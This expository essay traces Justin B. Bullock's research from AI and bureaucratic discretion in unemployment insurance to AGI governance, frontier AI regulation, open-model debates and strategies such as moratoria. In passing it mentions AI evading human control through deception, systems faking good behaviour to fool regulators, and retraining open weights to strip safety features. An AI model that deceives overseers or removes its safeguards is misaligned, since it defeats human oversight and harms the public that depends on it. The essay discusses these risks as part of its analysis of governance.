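# Justin B. Bullock's shift from AI in public administration to AGI and catastrophic risk

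## Bullock's early work on AI as a tool of bureaucracy, 2018 to 2022

Justin B. Bullock is a scholar of public administration, the field that studies how governments carry out their decisions. He first wrote about artificial intelligence as a tool that changes how officials judge individual cases. He now works on policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as Vice President of Policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. His concern has shifted from mistakes in government offices to catastrophic risk, which means harm to a whole society or to humanity, including a lasting loss of human control. He believes public administration can help people who work on that risk.

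Bullock took his doctorate in public administration and policy at the University of Georgia in 2014, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and taught at Texas A&M University, where he later gained tenure. Before he turned to AI, he studied wrong payments in unemployment insurance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and how information technology could reduce them. Bullock and Bagwell (2013), in *Bounded Rationality and Discrimination*, looked for systematic errors in those payments, drawing on Herbert Simon's point that officials make "boundedly rational" decisions because their time and mental capacity are limited. Bullock and Greer (2017), in *IT Can Be Done*, put much of the blame on the rules, which differ from state to state and accumulate until mistakes are inevitable. They also reported that the Department of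 Labor had lowered its error rate by aiming information technology at known sources of error, a finding that Texas A&M University (2017) publicised.

### Discretion moves from the street to the system

The official supplies discretion, the room to choose among permitted decisions in a particular case. Scholars of administration have long studied street-level bureaucracies, agencies such as police forces and welfare offices where front-line staff decide cases. In the early 2000s Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a drift away from that model. Staff first moved behind computer screens. Then the software began to settle cases itself, which left the real discretion with systems analysts and software designers. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy. For example, when a speed camera issues a fine, nobody looks at the driver, and the discretion lies with whoever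 set the threshold.

Bullock (2018) added AI to this story in a July conference paper, *Reforming Administration: Replacing Human Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*. He foresaw a "not too distant future" in which intelligent machines might be best at making administrative decisions at both street and system level, and he set out to weigh what government would gain and lose by replacing human decision-makers. His published work over the next two years was more cautious about replacing them.

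### Which tasks suit a machine

The systems then in use were narrow AI, which handles one task or a limited set of tasks, such as flagging suspect tax returns. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks; *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) later set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Bullock already distinguished narrow from general AI in his 2019 essay "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy", according to *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, Université Laval's French-language summary of the essay. In the essay he treated AI as an advanced information technology, a successor to the tools agencies already had.

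Some scholars thought such tools were reducing front-line discretion and might eliminate it. Critics called this view technological determinism and said its proponents defined discretion too narrowly, had little evidence and showed little interest in how staff actually used their computers. Bullock argued that the effect depends on the task. Computers reduce discretion in running a library, catching drivers who jump red lights or processing student loan applications. They increase it for firefighters and police officers, who face messy situations and can use better information. He therefore sorted tasks by complexity and uncertainty. He wanted people to keep making the decisions where both are high, but thought machines were the better choice where both are low, and possibly the fairer one, since they leave less room for favouritism.

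The essay's abstract also mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bullock dates his first reading on AGI to about 2016, but it is unclear how much concern about existential risk shaped his advice in this period. Université Laval's summary of the essay draws lessons for practice about efficiency, rapid diffusion, anonymity and psychological distance, all problems an agency might have with ordinary software. The summary also reports a passage on machines that go beyond their initial programming and learn how to learn. Bullock wrote that designers would have to give such machines values that match their own, and he expected problems with responsibility and control. AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem, which was an unusual topic for a public administration journal in 2019.

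With Matthew Young and Jesse Lecy, Bullock turned his sorting of tasks into a procedure. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use "artificial discretion" for cases where AI augments or automates the judgement of public officials. A manager who follows their procedure starts with one decision task, not a job or a department, and compares the machine with a real, unaided official doing the same task, since no official is perfect. The manager then asks how much discretion the task needs, which depends on how much uncertainty surrounds it. For example, staff can write down the steps for issuing a permit in advance, but they can't do that for responding to a flood. The manager also considers how many people the task involves, because each extra party adds constraints.

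AI can do three kinds of work. It can generate and simplify data, for instance by turning images or free text into records and finding patterns in them. It can support a person's decision, for instance with a prediction. Or it can decide the case autonomously. In *Risk Management in the AI Era*, a guide for public managers, Bullock and Young (2020) matched these uses to tasks, though they conceded that the three categories divide a continuum arbitrarily.

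| Discretion | Front-line task | Task across an organisation | Task among institutions | Suitable use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Data entry, permits | Running facilities | Statutory obligations | Autonomy |
| Medium | Foster care placement, parole | Hiring, performance management | Policy formulation | Decision support, prediction |
| High | Emergency response | Goal setting, strategic planning | Crisis management | Data generation and simplification |

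Young and colleagues judge whether AI is worth using by its scalability (how easily it takes on more cases), cost and quality. They find that AI has a clear advantage in scalability and cost, since a system is expensive to design but each further decision costs very little. They are less sure about quality, because software does not get tired or take bribes, but a system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudice in them. They then assess any proposal against Lester Salamon's five criteria for a tool of government: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility.

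Bullock and Young reserve autonomy for low-discretion tasks partly for technical reasons. These tasks hold few surprises, so software is likely to be faster, make fewer errors and cost less per task, while people doing such dull work get bored and make mistakes. Harder tasks involve conflicting goals and unforeseeable consequences. Their other reasons are political and moral. They expect the public to resist giving a machine final authority, and after a disaster people want a human to hold accountable, whether or not the response was any good.

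The two authors expected the technical part of the rule to date, describing the boundary between AI tools and human discretion as "a moving target". As software improves, only the political and moral part of the rule still applies. Bullock later revised the rule. It also had a gap from the start, because Young and colleagues allow automation where the quality of decisions varies a lot from one official to the next. That could cover a good deal of medium-discretion work, where officials have room to differ. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos (2025) treats the limit as a constitutional question and would keep people in charge of decisions that touch fairness, equity or rights. This gives the limit a firmer basis, because the argument does not weaken as the software improves.

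The practical stakes in the guide's case studies looked modest at the time. The city of Bryan, Texas, ran self-driving trolleys at seven to ten miles an hour, each with room for four passengers and two safety workers. Syracuse, New York, was buying back its streetlights to attach sensors to them, and its officials had decided against facial recognition in city cameras. Bullock and Young approved of both cities' caution. They also complained that public managers were caught between apocalyptic accounts of AI and people who dismissed it all as hype. One of their footnotes cites K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so they were aware of at least some of the literature on very powerful AI.

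### A routine claim and a disputed dismissal

Unemployment insurance, where Bullock's research began, is a good test of the framework. In an invented example, a warehouse closes and Ana, who worked there for six years, claims benefits. Her employer confirms the closure, the state already has her wage records, and the law sets the amount. Ben claims benefits after his employer dismissed him for repeated lateness. He says his manager kept changing his shifts by text message, sometimes too late for him to arrange childcare. An official has to decide whether he lost the job through his own fault.

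If a system costs $2 million to build and 20 cents per decision, and an official spends $20 worth of time on a claim like Ana's, the system pays for itself after about 101,000 claims. Quality is also easy to check because the records show the right answer, so under the framework, the machine should handle Ana's claim.

Ben's case might take $200 worth of an official's time. On cost alone it is the better candidate for automation: if the same system could handle such disputes at the same price, it would pay for itself after about 10,000 of them. This is awkward for the scheme, because automation saves the most money where the work is hardest, which leaves only quality and legitimacy as reasons not to automate. Both apply to Ben's case, since two fair-minded officials could disagree about him, no record settles who is right, and he will want somebody to hear his side. So AI may arrange the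 text messages and shift rotas into a dated timeline and retrieve similar past decisions, but the official decides.

Bullock and Young warn that even a support tool in effect replaces the official if supervisors punish staff for departing from its advice. Problems like Ben's, over how a worker left the job, are among the top three causes of overpayment listed on the US government's payment-accuracy page, *Employment & Training Administration*, which calls them "separation issues".

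### From single tasks to whole agencies

An agency that automates Ana's claims will probably employ fewer people who know how to judge Ben's. The task-by-task method misses such effects. To study them, Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) looked at bureaucratic form, the agency's place on the line from street level to system level. They compared two very different cases, AI in health insurance auditing and AI in policing, and found that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" along that line. The effect does not grow or shrink steadily as an agency becomes more computerised, and it can change direction. Two cases are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, so the finding is most useful as a warning against assuming a steady trend. Their more significant conclusion is that AI may speed up an agency's move to the system-level form even if the agency had resisted it before.

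The same year, Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim introduced the "artificial bureaucrat", an AI agent that fills an official's role rather than performing a single task. The earlier framework gives no clear answer on whether a machine may hold a post such as claims officer, because the job includes both data entry, which the framework would automate, and disputes like Ben's, which it would not.

Later writers have disagreed over whether "tool" is the right word. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble street-level bureaucrats more than neutral instruments. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the choice between tool and moral subject and class AI as part of the institution's structure. They hold that an artificial bureaucrat could do an official's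 work but never bear the official's responsibility, and they insist that the moral agents remain human and answer to elected officials.

### Harm without malice

Bullock's work on administrative evil also concerns responsibility. Administrative evil is serious harm by an organisation whose members may see themselves as only doing their jobs. Guy Adams and Danny Balfour developed the idea, using the Holocaust as one of their cases. In 2019, Young and colleagues listed a greater capacity for such evil among the possible drawbacks of AI. Bullock and Young later described one mechanism, in which software puts distance between officials and citizens, and people may do through it what they could not bring themselves to do face to face.

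*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021), by Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, describes five ways AI could lead an agency into such evil. The unemployment office can illustrate each of them. Quantification bias draws officials towards what they can count, so the office focuses on processing speed and overlooks hardship. Organisational value misalignment occurs when the system serves a goal other than the office's purpose, such as refusing claims to save money. Technical inscrutability means that nobody can explain a refusal or notice that it was wrong. AI exuberance leads managers to install a system before they know whether it works. Control centralisation lets a few people at the top steer thousands of decisions, with no clerk in between who might object.

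Bullock's view of centralisation in particular had changed. In 2019 Young and colleagues had noted, as part of the case for automation, that elected officials gain control when there are fewer human bureaucrats. In 2021 Bullock and three co-authors listed centralised control among the dangers. They offered their paper as a contribution to research on AI safety and value alignment, which brought Bullock closer to the people who study catastrophic risk. However, the five routes they described require only narrow AI and obedient officials, not AGI.

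### Human control inside the agency

In "Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control" (2022), Bullock, Hsini Huang and Kim asked who is in charge. Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government* (2024), builds on the article and cites it for the idea that organisations work because people specialise, authority passes down a hierarchy, and managers coordinate the whole. These features also let people control what an organisation does. If machines take over the specialised jobs, a manager has fewer subordinates to question and less idea of how a decision was reached.

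In a companion chapter, *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations*, Bullock, Huang, Kim and Young (2022) explicitly name dehumanisation and loss of human control as the critical challenges. Drawing on Simon and on Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, they expect AI to narrow the range of tasks for human officials, weaken the control of human managers and change the structure of bureaucracy itself. Loss of control here means that an agency head can no longer steer the agency, whereas people who fear catastrophic risk use the phrase to mean losing control over AI across the whole of society.

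In 2019, Bullock relied on a comparison between AI and older information technology. Kim later rejected this comparison in the dissertation, arguing that people have in principle kept control of conventional technologies, whereas AI can make decisions autonomously.

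## How Bullock came to work on AGI and catastrophic risk, 2016 to early 2025

In his profile on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is a central topic, Bullock writes that he was "very much ignorant of the discussions around AI" until about 2016. He then encountered the arguments about AGI and alignment through Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. They led him to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. If Bullock's dating is right, he already knew these arguments when he wrote his 2018 conference paper on replacing officials with machines. He continued to write mainly about government offices for several more years.

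In the same profile, Bullock announces that he is resigning his tenured post at Texas A&M "on July 1", without giving a year. He posted the identical text in LessWrong's welcome thread for May 2021, so the year was almost certainly 2021. He says he wants to write, create and learn without the "weird pressures and incentives" of a major research university, and that he is looking for new people to talk to. He doesn't say that fear of AGI made him resign, but LessWrong and its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, are among the communities that interest him most. He did not leave academia entirely. By 2023 he was affiliated with the University of Washington, and a later version of his profile calls him a visiting professor at Texas A&M.

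Bullock names the people who introduced him to the arguments about AGI, but he doesn't say which one convinced him. The closest he comes is saying he agrees with George Dyson, a historian of technology, that people may already have lost meaningful control over the internet. This became the subject of his next large project.

### Organisations as superintelligences

In November 2021 Bullock introduced a series of essays on LessWrong titled *How Humanity Lost Control and Humans Lost Liberty*. He opens by claiming that large organisations, such as states and corporations, are already superintelligences, that their goals conflict with the interests of humanity, and that people have lost much of their control over them. These organisations are immensely powerful, behave in ways that no single member intends, and now use software agents to pursue their goals. Bullock calls the combination of staff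 and machines a hybrid superintelligence because it has more memory and computing power than any person, or any organisation before computers, ever had.

His main example is Facebook, in *Over-Organization (Chapter 5)*, from April 2022. Herbert Simon had described organisations as offering people inducements to work towards the organisation's goals. Facebook offers its users social connection as its inducement. Its algorithm predicts what each kind of user will respond to, the company sells users' attention to advertisers, and users' preferences gradually come to fit the groups the algorithm has sorted them into. AI safety researchers usually treat people as the "principals" who give orders and the machine as the "agent" that should carry them out. Bullock thinks these roles have often been reversed for some time, with algorithms aligning people.

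This is a different worry from the one he would have found in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who feared that developers would build a very capable machine whose goals differed from human ones, and that humanity would lose control of its future to it. On that view, the urgent work is to solve the alignment problem. In Bullock's version, the loss of control is gradual and already under way, and it can continue even if nobody ever builds AGI. Solving the alignment problem might not help, because a perfectly obedient algorithm could serve an organisation that treats people badly. Bullock also kept the older worry, and he expected more capable machines to shift the balance further against people.

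One weakness in the argument is that "we" changes meaning. An individual user can't control Facebook, but an individual peasant couldn't control an empire either, and Bullock himself cites empires and churches as organisations that demanded nearly everything from their members. To show that humanity as a whole has lost control, he would need to show that legislatures, courts and shareholders can no longer make these organisations change course. He concedes that the loss isn't total. A simpler reading of the Facebook example is that executives choose what the algorithm maximises and could choose something else. If so, a few people have a great deal of power over everyone else, which is a bad but familiar political problem.

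Bullock goes further in *Welcome to Analogia! (Chapter 7)*, from July 2022, and suggests that the internet may have a kind of agency because it grows, repairs itself and reshapes the systems connected to it. "Analogia" is Dyson's name for a world in which digital machines have moved beyond programmable control. The chapter relies more on mood than on evidence. Markets and cities also grow and repair themselves without anybody in charge, but that doesn't mean they have agency.

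A reader who had finished the first six chapters asked Bullock for a call to action. He answered that power and property had accumulated in the hands of "non-human intelligences", by which he meant machine intelligences, large organisations and mass market production. The best remedy he knew was the novelist Aldous Huxley's proposal to spread power and property among as many people as possible. For individuals, he recommended a life guided by love, intelligence and freedom. He said he wasn't sure any of this would help. He also mentioned the remedy in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people stop and reverse technological progress. He wrote that, short of a global revolution, this was like proposing that natural evolution should stop.

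Huxley's own version, which Bullock reprints in *Over-digitalization* (2022), is more specific. Huxley wanted decentralisation, widespread small-scale ownership, limits on monopoly by states or corporations, and a division of political and economic power. But in the same passage he raised a serious objection. He thought a society of free small owners would be at the mercy of any neighbour with centralised, highly mechanised industry for as long as states prepare for war. Bullock reprints this objection without answering it. It applies to AI with little change, since a country that broke up its AI companies might fall behind one that didn't.

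Bullock planned about 25 chapters, including one called "Governing Superintelligence". By February 2025 he was working on policy, and the latest chapter in his list of LessWrong posts was still the eleventh, from September 2023.

### Frontier AI regulation and the problem of compliance

In July 2023 Bullock and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on how governments should regulate the most capable models (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow AI, even a system that designs poisons, because Bullock and his co-authors think more targeted rules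 would suit it better. The software in Bullock's unemployment offices is therefore well outside the definition.

Anderljung and colleagues think ordinary product rules handle these models badly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread. Meta released its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, for example, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to support safety standards, learn what developers are doing through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, and enforce the standards. The standards would include a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and continued monitoring afterwards. The enforcement options they describe range from voluntary certification, through public naming of offenders, fines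 and exclusion from the market, to government licences, which they would reserve for the highest-risk activities.

The paper is weak evidence of what Bullock believed. He was not among the six authors credited with a significant contribution, and according to a note on the first page, authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. His defence of the paper on LessWrong is better evidence.

A critic there had called its proposals unambitious. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a regulator might exclude a company from the market for repeatedly releasing harmful models and ignoring explicit instructions to stop. The critic replied that even one case of non-compliance "should not be allowed to happen, because it might kill everyone", and that preventing it would require something like government oversight of training runs. The critic considered fines and bad publicity hopeless against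 such a risk.

Bullock accepted that the tools were unambitious but said that ambition had not been the aim. The group included people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and he thought it significant that they could agree on anything governments should do next. He also pointed out to the critic that the section on licensing does allow for oversight of development. In answer to the main objection, he said he was "not sure" that perfect compliance exists, knew of no way to guarantee it, and didn't think it necessary for current models "or even very near term future models". He argued that governments should set up an ordinary regulatory process now, so that it would be working before anyone built a model that could kill everyone. One of the paper's main authors told the same critic that stronger versions of its proposals would be needed.

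Bullock's doubt about perfect compliance fits his early research on unemployment insurance, where even a good agency makes some errors. But an agency can recover an overpayment, and nobody can reverse the deaths a lethal model causes. Suppose a regulator secures compliance 99% of the time and companies build 20 models that would each be lethal if released in breach of the rules. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If perfect compliance is impossible, that is a reason not to build such models at all, or to impose controls that stop them before training. Bullock's reply therefore works only until lethal models arrive, and only if regulators move faster than developers.

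### Open models

That October, Bullock wrote about open-source AI, an issue on which his wish to spread power conflicted with his worry about catastrophe. Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. Supporters cited the benefits of open software, while opponents cited the risks. In *To open-source or to not open-source* (2023), a response to a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bullock called the choice between open and closed models a false one. There are several options between fully open and fully closed, such as staged release or access through a company's own servers. He noted that even Meta's Llama 2 was not fully open.

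He favoured "structured access", an idea from the researcher Toby Shevlane, in which people use a model through a controlled interface that limits harmful use and prevents them from copying or altering it. He also wanted a healthy system of audits. A reader objected that anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safety features. Bullock called this "spot on" and explained that by auditing he meant a process for deciding whether to release a model at all. Only this kind of audit avoids the objection, because once the weights are public, an audit of the original model reveals little about altered versions.

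Structured access leaves the company in charge, so it doesn't move power away from the large organisations Bullock had discussed a year earlier. He didn't address this. He asked how much danger open release adds beyond that of building and deploying powerful models at all, and said in the comments that he wasn't sure the most extreme risks came from openness. He also asked whether anyone could prevent leaks under stricter rules. The LLaMA case suggests this would be difficult.

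### Planning for several futures

Bullock did most of his work on catastrophic risk in this period as a senior researcher at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. In 2024 he wrote about scenario planning with Elliot McKernon, and with three other colleagues he set out a research agenda for the organisation's AI Clarity programme. Scenario planning is at the core of that programme, according to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on its approach. Scenario planners choose a few uncertain features of the world, combine their possible values into several plausible futures, and test each strategy against all of them, whereas forecasters try to work out which future is likely. Three features with three possible values each give 27 futures, so scenario planners soon need a more systematic method than group discussion.

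In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (June 2024), Katzke and Bullock proposed "existential security" as a goal for AI governance strategy. This is a state in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or at least long enough for people to decide what future they want. A theory of victory describes such a state and a believable way to reach it. It should guide action, hold up across different scenarios, and avoid locking humanity into a bad or mediocre future.

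They reject the idea that society can simply keep managing the risk, because any risk that stays above a negligible level will end in catastrophe if it lasts long enough. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through a century but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. The critic of the white paper had told Bullock much the same the year before. But their own standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is looser than it sounds. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected time of 1,000 years and still leaves almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe within a century.

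Their precedent is the atomic bomb. After 1945 Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein hoped for international control, while Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Neither happened, and Katzke and Bullock don't count mutual deterrence as a victory because it depends on nuclear powers behaving rationally. AI is harder to control in some ways, because its many peaceful uses make a ban harder to defend and a thief can copy a model. But AI can also help with defence, whereas a nuclear weapon can't stop one already on its way.

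They consider three possible victories and choose none of them:

- A moratorium would stop development beyond some threshold through international agreement and control of computing power. One LessWrong commenter objected that as algorithms improve, an ordinary laptop might eventually run a dangerous model, so a permanent ban would have to cover personal computers as well as data centres.
- An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, with the power to enforce existential security. A mistake in its design could become permanent.
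- Defensive acceleration would favour technologies that protect people, so that defence stays ahead of attack. Companies may lack the incentive to do this, and nobody can reliably predict which technologies will turn out to be defensive.

An AI Leviathan is nearly the opposite of the remedy Bullock took from Huxley. He now treated the moratorium as a serious option, though it is a milder form of the Erewhonian ban that two years earlier he had compared to stopping evolution.

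In December, in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compared three approaches and asked which circumstances suit each. Under cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and spread protective AI widely. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, in law or in effect, and races to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium slows or pauses frontier development to buy time. They argue that the best choice depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. They define transformative AI as AI that could fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

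| Time until transformative AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

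If transformative AI is extremely close (their example is 2027), a moratorium becomes more attractive even if alignment is easy, because misuse and conflict between states could still do great damage. If alignment is very hard, racing makes no sense, because nobody could control the resulting AI, whoever built it.

The three researchers based these preferences on their own judgement, without data or a formal model. They assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no preference among them, though they admit the second assumption is unrealistic. They prefer a moratorium in the most dangerous cases, but they also rank it as the hardest strategy to bring about. Cooperative development is their default, partly because a government can later tighten it into a moratorium, whereas a country that has begun to race will struggle to regain its rivals' trust.

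That advice assumes that governments will notice when it's time to switch. Martin and colleagues expect moderately difficult alignment to include systems that fake good behaviour. A government fooled by such systems would think alignment was easy, and might keep cooperating or start racing when it should have stopped. Waiting for better evidence is only safe if the evidence can be trusted, which makes the moderate scenarios the most troubling part of the comparison. The three researchers also say that these scenarios most need further work.

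Bullock gives no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI in his account of how he came to the subject. The comparison of strategies deliberately assumes neither, and allows for AGI arriving in anywhere from about three years to more than thirty. He came closest to a timeline in 2023, when he said that very near-term models would not need perfect compliance, which implies he thought there was still some time to build a regulator.

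Bullock's work at Convergence also covered the economy. In February 2025 he and three co-authors published a report on Threshold 2030, a conference about modelling economic futures with AI.

### A global agency

In January 2025 Bullock proposed a Global AGI Agency in a report he wrote with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. He compares two designs for the AI involved. A Unitary Agent is a single system that plans and acts as a whole. In an "open agency", many systems with limited roles propose and check plans while people make the decisions. The term comes from K. Eric Drexler, whose work Bullock and Young had cited in 2020.

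An open agency is much like a bureaucracy, with its specialised posts and limited authority. Bullock had noticed the resemblance earlier, in a LessWrong comment suggesting that Max Weber's account of officials could help people design narrow AI systems that work together. He made this conditional on Drexler being right that AI would advance slowly, through many such systems. If one system became far more capable than the others, dividing the work among limited roles would offer much less protection.

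Bullock also raised ten challenges to his own proposal. A global agency strong enough to control AGI would itself be a very large organisation with very capable machines, which fits his 2021 definition of a hybrid superintelligence.

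## The 2025 argument about AGI and the state

Within weeks of proposing the Global AGI Agency, which would have stood above national governments, Bullock turned to what AGI would do inside them. He, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier posted *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* in February 2025 and revised it in March. They ask whether free societies can survive AGI, and they fear that it could make governments either too strong or too weak.

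### Two ways out of the corridor

Both failures concern state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, enforce the law and provide services. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think liberty survives only where the power of the state is roughly balanced by the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and resist the state. They call this zone the narrow corridor. They use Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, to describe what lies on either side. A despotic Leviathan dominates society, while an absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect rights.

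*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) charts real countries this way. Britain and the United States stay in the corridor, with state and society growing stronger together. China leaves it on the despotic side after 1949 and Iran after 1979, while both state and society stay weak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These placings largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's own, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the models' training data presumably included material about their book.

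Bullock and colleagues stress that technology can shift the balance of power between state and society. Factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining. By the same reasoning, AGI that replaced workers would make strikes much less effective.

The main route to despotism in the paper is surveillance. A government can regulate only what it can see, and watching most of what people do takes too much work. Police now look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI system could analyse every feed as it came in, and the state could then punish every minor offence. The paper's example is the US road safety regulator's 2022 recall of Tesla software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers do this all the time at empty junctions. The three authors say the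 law forbids it so that traffic officers can use their discretion in borderline cases. Once software drives, the regulator can see every rolling stop, and it demands a level of obedience that people would find draconian. The authors also see a benefit, since strict enforcement exposes bad laws and may push legislators to rewrite them. This is optimistic, because a government that likes having grounds to punish anyone has no reason to repeal those laws.

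The absent Leviathan results if citizens, companies and criminals adopt AGI faster than governments do. They could build financial structures and false identities too intricate for officials to follow, coordinate insurgencies, or swamp agencies with the activity of billions of AI agents. This would look little like Congo, because some private actors would be extremely capable. The scenario also exposes a difficulty in the framework, which counts both a citizen with a chatbot and the company that owns the model as "society". If a company became strong enough to defy the government while ordinary people gained nothing, the chart would still show a stronger society. Bullock's 2021 essays had treated such companies as a threat to liberty.

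### Automation by default

The paper examines AGI at three levels of government: individual decisions, the organisation of agencies, and democratic control. For individual decisions, Bullock and colleagues keep the 2019 criteria of scalability, cost and quality, and they still accept the earlier limits on narrow AI. But they argue that AGI may "by definition" beat people on all three, so good government would "essentially demand widespread automation". For most tasks, an artificial bureaucrat would make the decision by default.

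The argument relies heavily on the phrase "by definition". Machines already had the advantage in scalability and cost. Quality was the criterion in doubt, and the definition of AGI settles it without any evidence. The paper also says that AI's comparative advantage would grow in essentially all domains. That is impossible in the economist's sense of the term, which refers to what someone does relatively best. If computing power were scarce, an agency should still give people the work where machines outperformed them least. Automation by default follows only if AI agents are both better than people and very cheap.

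Suppose they are. Nothing changes for Ana, because the 2019 framework already assigned routine claims like hers to a machine. For Ben, who disputes his dismissal for lateness, an AI agent now reads the text messages, questions him and his manager, compares past rulings and writes a decision. If this costs $2, against $200 for an official's time, a state with 50,000 such disputes a year would spend $100,000 instead of $10 million. In 2019, quality and legitimacy were both reasons to pay the difference. AGI removes the first by assumption, so legitimacy alone has to justify the extra $9.9 million a year. Ho, Martin and colleagues explain in *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) that US rules still require civil servants to make these determinations. The law would therefore have to change first.

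Bullock and colleagues still leave some work for people. Officials would supervise fleets of AI agents and might keep in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy. Bullock and colleagues also use the economists' term "nostalgic" jobs for work that survives largely because people prefer a human to do it. Conducting Ben's hearing might qualify, though he would probably consider being heard a right rather than a matter of taste, as "nostalgic" implies.

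The three authors also expect AGI to be fairer, and they give a good example. The US tax authority audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits, partly because an automated system picks returns that are simple enough for it to handle. More capable AI could ignore trivial discrepancies and audit the complicated returns of the rich. The case also counts against Bullock's seemingly cautious 2019 rule of automating the simplest tasks first, because simple tax returns tend to belong to poor people. The agency's leaders would still decide whether to use a better system to audit the rich.

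Bullock's own data are less encouraging about complicated cases. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote with three others, examined audits of unemployment claims in all 50 states from 2002 to 2018. Auditors held the agency at least partly responsible for an error in 7.34% of claims. Where a state's rules were simple, electronic filing made no detectable difference to the error rate. Where the rules were complex, the rate was about 2.5 times higher if electronic filing was common. This is evidence about online forms, not AI, and the states that relied on them most may have had busier or less experienced staff. Still, it suggests that automation that works for simple cases may not work for complicated ones.

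Newer systems fail at different tasks. Ho and colleagues tested five state unemployment chatbots that used generative AI, and four gave sensible guidance to a user who had quit because of an unpleasant boss. But several made mistakes with dates and sums. Florida's chatbot correctly said that a claimant who had earned $3,000 in their best quarter needed 1.5 times that amount, then concluded that $7,000 was too little. The chatbots therefore did better on problems like Ben's than on problems like Ana's, which goes against the 2019 ranking of tasks. However, giving general advice is much easier than weighing disputed evidence, and an ordinary calculator would have prevented Florida's mistake.

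### One vast system, or Weber's hierarchy without people

Bullock and colleagues imagine two designs for an agency. In the first, a single vast AGI system does all the work, copying itself when cases pile up and sharing information among the copies. This is the most extreme form of system-level bureaucracy, and it addresses Herbert Simon's point about bounded rationality. The second keeps Max Weber's hierarchy of defined posts, written records and learnable rules, but fills the posts with AI agents. Weber thought modern administration struggled with speed, impartiality, predictability and the growing complexity of law, and the three authors expect AGI agents to do better than people on all four.

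Weber's design looks safer because one agent could gather the facts in Ben's case, a second could decide it and a third could hear his appeal. But if all three are copies of one model, Ben is appealing to the system that ruled against him. The paper acknowledges that a model shared by many agencies could make harmful decisions on a large scale. Vredenburgh also worries that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral attitudes too uniform. Among a hundred human referees, some will be lenient and some harsh. This variation is unfair to claimants, but it makes someone more likely to object to a cruel rule.

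The paper singles out centralised control as possibly the most important of the routes to administrative evil that Bullock helped describe in 2021. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), a response to the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, gives a practical reason. Replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge undertaking, but a leader could quite easily swap one AI system for another, or turn a welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt. The same power would let a newly elected government quickly do what its voters wanted, so even democratic leaders will want it. Weber's hierarchy offers little protection because whoever controls the model controls every post.

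### Digital twins

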